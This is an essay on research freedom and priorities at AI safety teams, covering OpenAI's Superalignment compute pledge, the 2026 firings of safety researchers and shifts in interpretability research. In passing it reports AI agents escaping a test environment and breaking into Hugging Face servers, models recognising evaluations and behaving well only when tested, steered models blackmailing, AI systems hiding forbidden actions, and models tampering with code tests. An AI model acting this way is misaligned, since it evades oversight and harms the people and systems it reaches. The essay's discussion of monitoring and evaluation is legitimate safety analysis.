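Some people in the field would like more time to think. Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studying questions such as how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that he often met people in AI who wished for similar "time and space" to work out their views. He had not yet started at Anthropic, so he wasn't describing work there, but his remark suggests that a funder with no model to release could offer freedom that people elsewhere in the field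 found scarce. Even so, Carlsmith did most of his independent writing outside his paid hours, and his employer tolerated the negative effect on his main job.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. The team started with a definite plan, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then use huge amounts of computing power to expand the effort. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team.

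The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying this was "not a small amount".

OpenAI directed the Superalignment team's work by choosing both the problem and the general approach. But the company called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected the team's priorities to change substantially. The arrangement was more like William Shockley's semiconductor group at Bell Labs than the day a week Google engineers could spend on their own projects. The researchers worked full-time on a broad goal and supposedly had a large supply of computing power, the most expensive resource they needed.

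One of the people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said that OpenAI never explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent. This person described several possible readings. To see how much they differ, suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and would use them for four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year | Total over four years |
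|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5 percent every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1 percent at first, the rest at the end | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 chip-years |

The first reading would give the team four times as much compute as either of the others. Under the last one, a team with 1 percent of the chips in its first year would be on schedule. The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the company's supply in July 2023. If the supply later grew to 500,000 chips, even the 20,000 chips promised under the generous reading would be only 4 percent of the total.

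OpenAI's Superalignment team got far less than 20 percent, according to about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI gave it an ordinary computing budget, reassessed every quarter. Researchers with a new project could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who helped make the decisions.

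Two years later, the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That would fit the last reading in the table, though few people who heard the promise in 2023 would have understood it that way.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. At the time, departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their equity if they criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about that provision and that the company had never used it. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Still, the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike supported them under his own name.

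Five people said the team's shortage of computing got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman with Sutskever's vote, but another said the team had been short from the beginning. Both accounts could be true. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure its share.

A promise that depends on one executive's influence is much weaker than the legal minimum for discretionary research at the weapons laboratories. OpenAI's researchers had only an announced figure, with no agreed way to calculate it.

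Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. Then, a little over ten months into the four-year programme, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI kept the pledge, at least on paper, after the team was gone. Later that year, senators asked the company what share of its computing it was devoting to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it would continue to honour its promise of 20 percent for, in NDTV's words, "safety-related research over multiple years".

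OpenAI's original announcement expected "many teams" to contribute, so the Superalignment team was never certain to receive all the promised computing. But the announcement dedicated that computing to the alignment of superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT. "Safety-related research" could include both, so a company could meet this broader promise by counting work it was going to do anyway.

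### Why free time may not help without computers

Reserved computing power is harder to protect than reserved time because it comes from a shared pool. An executive can turn down a request for it without changing anyone's schedule, and another team can use the same chips that afternoon. A free day belongs to one person, so a manager who takes it back has to find that person other work.

The Superalignment researchers already worked on the subject full time, which is five times what Google's rule offered. But a shortage of computing power held back their more ambitious ideas, according to one of Kahn's sources. If an experiment needs 500 chips for a week and the team can spare only 50, it will take at least ten weeks. With 5 chips, it will take almost two years. Another free day each week would not make the experiment finish any sooner, and some experiments on large models can't run on so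 few chips at all.

Time alone is enough for some safety research. A researcher can read records of how a model behaved, test a small model or work out an argument on paper. Free time may therefore steer people toward questions that need few other resources.

AI agents may make access to computing matter even more. In April 2026 Anthropic's alignment team described agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. With agents like these, a person can start a great deal of work in one free hour, much like the Google engineer who tries speculative ideas in a second window. But the company still has to let that person run the agents and the experiments, so the computing budget may limit exploration more than a lack of free time does.

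### Moving safety researchers into other teams

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it folded the work into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. On that reading, researchers would have less room for questions that current models could not yet answer.

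It is reasonable to argue for mixing safety researchers with everyone else. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the idea seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A separate team can end up without allies, as Xerox PARC did. A safety method is useless if the people training the models ignore it, and they may be more likely to adopt one from a colleague who works nearby.

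Researchers can work alongside developers, as they did at Bell Labs, without reporting to the managers responsible for products. A separate safety team has a leader who can refuse to lend its researchers to the next launch, whereas each researcher has to refuse alone if they report to different managers.

OpenAI broke up other safety groups as well. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that after the company's Preparedness team changed leaders twice, its work on catastrophic risks was spread across several other teams. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI (artificial general intelligence) readiness team, which was named for AI that can do most things a person can. Rosie Campbell, who had joined that team in 2021, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, she said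 the company was "very research-focused" when she arrived and people commonly discussed safety, but it had become more like a product organisation.

Closing a team does not prove that its members lost their freedom, since some may have continued the same work under another manager. But by August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Leike and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman both went to Anthropic.

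This ability to leave is a kind of freedom, and few 3M chemists had as much of it. Researchers who can quickly find a job at another frontier developer, or start a company as Sutskever did, have some bargaining power over what they work on. That bargaining power protects famous researchers best, and an employee who had to give up equity to speak freely had less of it.

### Disagreement and the October 2026 dismissals

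Researchers who choose awkward questions also need to be able to discuss the answers. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

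OpenAI said in a statement that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

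The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had objected to her opening an executive's email. It had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed the access when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

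Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained themselves further in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while Korbak worked on it, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood. They said Balesni had been arranging commitments among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and that he had discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also said Wang had clicked on a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

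None of them claims that OpenAI ordered them to drop a research topic. They say that, until then, staff could disagree openly and consult outside experts. Their letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development, so large-scale dissent was evidently possible there.

A company that holds valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. But the dismissals could discourage other researchers whichever side is right. If OpenAI doesn't explain what was allowed, cautious employees may avoid useful conversations with outsiders that the company would have permitted. The three asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with external safety organisations. This modest reform would help even if their dismissals were justified.

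Twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

Earlier dismissals left similar doubts. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked. In early 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. In each case the company gave a reason other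 than disagreement, and outsiders have no good way to check it.

Not every departure in 2026 was about researchers' freedom. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and planned to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he blamed competition for pushing every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and wanted independent organisations to check on them. He did not complain that managers had restricted his choice of research. His former manager, Evan Hubinger, had said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10 percent. Anthropic seems to tolerate a good deal of open pessimism, but safety researchers who can say anything and choose all their projects may still have no control over how fast the company builds its models.

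### Where some safety findings began

Few published safety results come with a clear account of who had the idea and whether it was part of their job. The available accounts describe several ways these results came about, but none credits time reserved for exploration.

The Superalignment team's best-known result came from its official plan. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising superintelligence. When OpenAI announced the team five months earlier, it had already listed the question of how models apply human supervision to tasks that people can't supervise. The researchers may still have had considerable freedom in designing the experiments.

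Anthropic's alignment team later gave the same problem to its automated researchers. OpenAI had originally wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. As with Ethernet and Xerox, closing or neglecting a line of research at one company did not stop another from pursuing it. Leike had moved to Anthropic by then, but the published summary does not indicate whether he was involved in the project.

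Evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognise that they are being tested, has a different history. It is a serious problem for safety research because a model might behave well only during the test. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, Balesni was "one of the first people to notice" it. He was then at Apollo Research, an independent organisation he had helped found in 2023, where he studied AI systems that pursue unintended goals. He seems to have noticed it while looking closely at models as part of his normal work, much as Karl Jansky discovered star noise. But the letter was partly a defence of its signatories' careers, and it gives no details of how he noticed.

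The three dismissed researchers also started a paper on chain-of-thought monitorability before they joined OpenAI. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and monitorability is how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading it. The paper argued that such monitoring was a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. People from across the industry wrote it as a joint statement, so it probably needed a lot of conversation and very little computing.

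OpenAI then hired the paper's authors and let them continue their work. Korbak joined specifically to work on monitorability and later helped investigate why it had declined in the company's newest models. Like Bell Labs, OpenAI steered its research partly through hiring. These researchers had found the question before joining, and they needed contacts outside the company to keep working on it.

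## Should safety teams keep open-ended research when time may be short?

Safety teams should probably keep some open-ended research even if very powerful AI is only a few years away. A short deadline is a good reason to avoid slow projects, but undirected work can be quick. Interpretability is the most useful test case. Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025 and Anthropic's a year later both announced that they had turned away from a long-term scientific aim and explained why.

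### Reading a model like source code

Developers train an AI model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result is a huge collection of numbers that even they can't read. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues proposed working out a model's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a finished program back into "human-readable source code". Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes Elhage and colleagues' hope that it would explain existing safety problems and perhaps help people anticipate those of more powerful models.

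Early researchers found that many of a model's neurons, simple units that each respond to some inputs and not others, seemed to have several unrelated functions. The most famous one, in a model that recognised images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that was right, researchers could not understand a network by reading its neurons one at a time.

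Researchers built sparse autoencoders to get around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that splits the first model's internal activity into many separately readable features. At any moment, that activity is a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder rewrites it as

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is the fixed pattern of numbers for one feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is present. There may be many thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the *a*s to zero for any one input. Suppose only two features remain active, one that usually appears in texts about Paris and one that usually appears in questions. A researcher can then guess that the model is processing a question about Paris. The difference between *x* and its rebuilt version is the approximation error.

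### What DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on this method, and Nanda and colleagues now think they measured their progress badly. They found designs with lower approximation error for the same number of active features, but they could not tell how useful that improvement was. Zero error would have been excellent but was never likely, and nobody knew how small the error had to be before people could rely on the features.

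The team learned more when they tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They had expected a detector built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly when researchers tried to make a model forget something. But they did help people find things they had not thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model knows any facts about a person or place. The team therefore cut back this research but did not call the method useless. Others have continued to work on it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June, for example, includes a new version of the method from the company's fellowship programme.

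By December 2025, DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team still regards reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but it thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good working on safety problems testable on current models.

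This experience is weak evidence against curiosity-driven research. The work on sparse autoencoders had a definite goal and a metric, which improved. A manager who reviewed it in mid-2024 would have seen steady progress. By the team's own account, its mistake was to pursue a metric that didn't track what it needed to know. That can happen just as easily on an assigned project.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

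DeepMind's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly suppressed this awareness with a steering vector. To make one, researchers give a model two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test, then subtract one pattern of internal activity from the other. The difference roughly represents "this is a test", and they subtract a scaled copy of it from the model's activity as it runs. With this vector applied, measured misalignment rose from 0 to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite the effort researchers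 had put into them.

Nanda and colleagues consider the tests highly contrived, so the 8 percent does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. They also say the vector might include something related to misalignment, in which case steering could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened.

They use the problem to illustrate a carefully planned project, in which a team that wants to evaluate future models looks for a way to stop them from behaving differently under test, then tries its methods on a current model. Lindsey's team instead started by wondering what would happen if it steered the model toward treating a situation as real, and found that the model blackmailed more often. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail, so a team that cared only about the mentions could have finished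 early and missed the result. The theory of impact fits the project well in hindsight, but Nelson had noticed at Bell Labs that good researchers can often explain a hunch clearly only after it has succeeded.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts, but over the previous year had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

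Most of the reasons concerned urgent needs. Reading what a model writes was becoming less reliable for catching problems, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to work out why. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better.

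In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. They train two copies of a model together. One turns internal activity into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activity from the description alone. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, but they became more informative as it went on. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it.

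The training again rewards accurate reconstruction, the same kind of measure that had misled DeepMind's team, but this time the researchers also tested the method on a practical task. AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those without. An undated critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of the internal activity produced a given description, and that the description may be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised the need for other evidence and checked their audit findings with independent methods.

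Lindsey's team still lists "basic science of model cognition and generalization" among its research directions. Generalisation here means how training on some examples changes a model's behaviour in other situations. Urgent investigations could crowd out this work without anyone deciding to end it, as may have happened to Karl Jansky's study of star noise. But Jansky made his discovery while investigating a practical problem, and a team that investigates misbehaving models should see plenty that it can't explain.

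### A second look at neurons

Meanwhile, basic research on single neurons was producing surprising results elsewhere. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, including an example Cammarata had helped discover. In the image model that early researchers had studied, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on ordinary design faults. In an improved version with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

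Cammarata also estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one modern language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and methods, and Cammarata admits that the 90 percent estimate depends on what counts as one job, but the gap between them is very large.

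A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated topics can have a simple role. One neuron from a November study is active for both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the Bible. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Bible question asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

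However, a model can be hard to read even if its neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how few neurons one model could use on each word or part of a word without making much worse predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person might therefore be able to read almost any neuron in a large model but be unable to follow all the neurons that help choose one word.

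DeepMind's team had listed superposition among the obstacles to full reverse-engineering. If Cammarata is right, some of the pessimism that led the team to stop pursuing that goal was based on a mistake, which people found by continuing to study an unfashionable question. These results still don't show that full reverse-engineering is possible.

The neuron work also reached practical tests quickly. On the same day as their first paper, Shone and Dunlap published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which tested neurons as safety tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than detectors trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing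 it.

A frontier developer might reasonably leave this kind of research to others. Goodfire could study models that anyone can download, and a developer can try to buy what Goodfire finds. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

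Independent organisations can also take on more distant aims. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center wants to use facts about what a model has learned to estimate how likely it is to fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) says that the group's recent ideas have led to many concrete technical problems to work on, and that solving some of them has clarified the larger aim. This suggests that long-term research can get some feedback along the way.

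But outsiders can't study a model that a company has not released, or read its private training records. There are also few of them: *Reverse engineering*, a page of the Shallow Review, puts the whole effort at 100 to 200 full-time researchers, and some of the people it names work at frontier developers. It makes sense for safety teams to focus their own exploration on what only they can see.

### Two weeks of curiosity

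DeepMind's two-week time-box, which can be extended once, suits this kind of work. Before it starts, researchers choose a robustly useful setting, one where discoveries would probably matter under several theories of impact. Real cases of deception and records of a frontier model's training qualify. Tiny models generally do not, because their quirks may not appear in larger ones. Every few days, researchers stop to ask what the main idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. At the end, they look for a proxy task, which can be as simple as predicting how a change will affect the model's behaviour, and ideally talk to someone outside the project.

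Nanda describes an exploration of this kind in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team read records of Gemini 3's training to see what was there. They found some evidence that the model recognised tests, along with odd remarks such as "My trust in reality is fading". However, Nanda and colleagues say the reading became much more productive once they had a tentative goal.

To see how the stopping rule works, suppose a researcher starts reading records of a model that writes software on 4 January 2027 and arranges a review with a colleague for 15 January. By 12 January she has noticed that the model often writes something frustrated just before it tampers with the tests that check its code. At the review she can't yet say how to check whether the frustration matters, so she takes her one extension, to 29 January.

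On 400 new tasks, the model tampers with the tests 80 times. She then predicts that, if frustration is the cause, adding a sentence to the prompt saying that some tests may be faulty will at least halve that count. She decides in advance to drop the idea if the count stays above 40. If it falls to 36, she can propose a focused project on preventing tampering. If it falls only to 71, she stops on 29 January, after four weeks. Even a count of 36 would not prove her explanation, because the sentence might work for some other reason, but it would show that she had found something worth pursuing.

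Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how quickly a researcher can recognise a good idea. Suppose she has 40 weeks, and one idea in ten is good. With an eight-week limit she can try five ideas, and if eight weeks is always enough to recognise a good one, she will find 0.5 on average. With a two-week limit she can try 20, including two good ones on average. If she can recognise half of the good ideas within two weeks, she will find one, twice as many as with the longer limit. If she can recognise only a fifth, she will find 0.4, and the longer limit is slightly better. The short limit also favours ideas that are easy to check, so a team that uses it for everything will keep missing good ideas that are harder to check.

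One Anthropic project, supervised by Lindsey, might have failed the two-week test. It began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character. They needed this pattern before they could ask a testable question, such as whether strengthening it would make the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Nanda and colleagues think that starting with a testable goal might have led nowhere.

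They are willing to relax their limits for Lindsey's team because it has good judgement and is often among the first to look inside a new model, where there is a lot to find. The exception is sensible, but it applies to safety teams at frontier developers more than to almost anyone else. Elsewhere in the post, they also describe the time-box as a check-in, after which researchers may continue if they see progress and consciously decide to. That version is easier to defend than a strict limit of one extension.

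### Arguments over curiosity

Richard Ngo objects to DeepMind's approach partly because breakthroughs are hard to predict. He also thinks that considering only plans that should work within ten years creates a "sense of scarcity and tension" that is bad for science. He distinguishes engineering, which tries to make models more aligned, from science that might explain something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks that engineering relies partly on luck, whereas if the science works, people should know in advance that it will. He complained that everyone seemed to have given up, but later conceded that this was too sweeping and that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than his other targets.

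Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the discussion below the post by Nanda and colleagues that nearly all progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that measures like monitoring a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe. Small improvements can add up. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and three measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, the total falls to about 10 percent.

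This arithmetic assumes that the measures don't all fail for the same reason and that none makes matters worse. Ngo doubts that incremental work, even by many people, will reliably improve things. Shah replied that every part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10 percent chance of doing harm, but that the expected effect is clearly positive. They may therefore disagree partly about whether to choose the work with the best average result or the work least likely to backfire.

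Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, made a more practical case for the old aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after DeepMind's post. Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugging tool, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. People who know why a safety method works are also more likely to know when it will stop working, and Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point.

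Gao agrees with DeepMind that researchers need feedback, but thinks ambitious work already provides it. Researchers can test an explanation of a mechanism by disabling everything else in the model and checking whether the behaviour still occurs. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, it does this in new models that it trains specially to be readable, so the comparison is not quite fair.

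One commenter replied that no person could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much of the world's detail. But the commenter still wanted ambitious interpretability to continue, since its results seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems. Gao and DeepMind mostly disagree about how many people should do this work and which measures of progress to trust.

Bau's deeper disagreement with DeepMind is about what interpretability is for. He does not think catching deceptive models is its most important use. He would put more effort into helping people learn from AI, so that they continue to understand the world, and he wants scientists to investigate what thinking is even if the answer has no practical value. These are good reasons for a university to fund interpretability, but they are less persuasive for a safety team, whose job is to prevent harm, unless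 the research also makes models safer.

Wei Dai agrees that curiosity drives important discoveries, but points out that it also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous. He thinks his own early interest in cryptocurrency may have done more harm than good, and he hesitates to tell even safety researchers to follow their interests. Google's history partly supports his concern. If Demis Hassabis is even roughly right about how much of the AI industry rests on Google's research, the company's exploratory work helped start the race that safety teams now worry about.

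Ngo answered that the early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside when it began scaling up whatever improved measurable results. In his view, the trouble came from too little curiosity, though he admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to events afterwards. In any case, Dai's concern also applies to assigned research, because a focused project on how models reason could help someone build a more powerful one. A safety team can ask at the end of each time-box whether publishing the result would be dangerous, since it would know much more by then than at the start.

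### How much difference a deadline makes

DeepMind's case for quick projects rests partly on the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon. In December 2025, its team took the possibility of arrival within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030) seriously enough to especially value work that would produce results by then. In 2026, Anthropic thought that AI might automate research as soon as early 2027.

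"As soon as" early 2027 describes an early possibility, and a team has to plan for later dates too. If it treated early 2027 as a firm deadline, it would have to abandon much more than basic science. Research that takes 6 to 18 months from December 2026 will be ready between June 2027 and June 2028, so most of Anthropic's medium-term work would be too late.

One way to compare projects is to multiply each one's value by its chance of finishing in time. Suppose a quick project has a 90 percent chance and a four-year project has a 30 percent chance. The four-year project must then be worth three times as much to be equally attractive. If the team expects to have more time, and the chances are 98 and 80 percent, it needs to be worth only about 1.2 times as much. Short timelines therefore raise the standard for slow research a great deal without ruling it out.

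The calculation also assumes that the quick project's value will last. If Gao is right that many quick methods will fail on future models, a team should count only the benefit they provide before they fail. This matters less if the critical period comes soon, because the models will probably resemble current ones. A later critical period would also give slow research more time to succeed. A team that doesn't know when the period will come has good reason to do some quick research and some slow research.

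None of this counts against a two-week exploration, which can finish before almost any deadline a team could usefully plan for. The history of the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 also shows that a project can begin with curiosity and still help with an audit before a model's release. But a short time limit gives up some of the benefits of freedom. The Hughes biologists needed years to pull ahead, and nobody has shown that a series of two-week explorations would have the same effect.

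DeepMind's team would favour frequent tests of progress even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away, because it thinks research with feedback moves faster. This part of its argument doesn't depend on any forecast, but it is harder to check because research that ends early leaves no record of what it might have found.

### Can AI agents explore?

AI agents that run experiments could change these calculations by speeding up slow research. If agents could finish a four-year project in one year, it would be much more likely to be ready in time. One supporter of ambitious interpretability, commenting on Gao's post, hoped that agents would do much of the work and thought people could prepare now by developing the methods.

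Agents already make some kinds of exploration practical. At five minutes per neuron, a person would need about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work, to describe a million neurons in a model. Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions instead, then tested whether the descriptions could predict when the neurons would be active. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose neurons for their safety tests.

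In these examples, however, people had already chosen the question and had a way to check the answers. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers proposed their own ideas, but people had set the problem. With such agents in 2024, DeepMind's team could have reduced its sparse autoencoders' approximation error much faster and still not known whether that was useful. Agents may also find ways to score well on a proxy task without solving the real problem. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could do very well on a badly designed test but miss every careful liar.

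So far, the evidence that agents speed up measurable work is much better than the evidence that they can find questions worth asking. But exploration includes a lot of measurable work. Suppose a researcher with a ten-day time-box needs two days to notice something odd and eight to check whether it is real. If agents reduce the checking to one day, she can try three ideas instead of one. Even if checking took no time, she could try only five, because she would still need two days to notice each one.

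Agents also increase the measurable output her manager gives up by letting her read transcripts. If she could spend those two days directing agents on an assigned problem, and they now produce ten times as much as she used to, her manager gives up ten times as much. In Hellmann and Thiele's model, more productive assigned work has the same effect as a bigger bonus for it, and employees drop ideas they would once have pursued. A safety team could find its researchers exploring less even though each idea takes fewer resources to explore.
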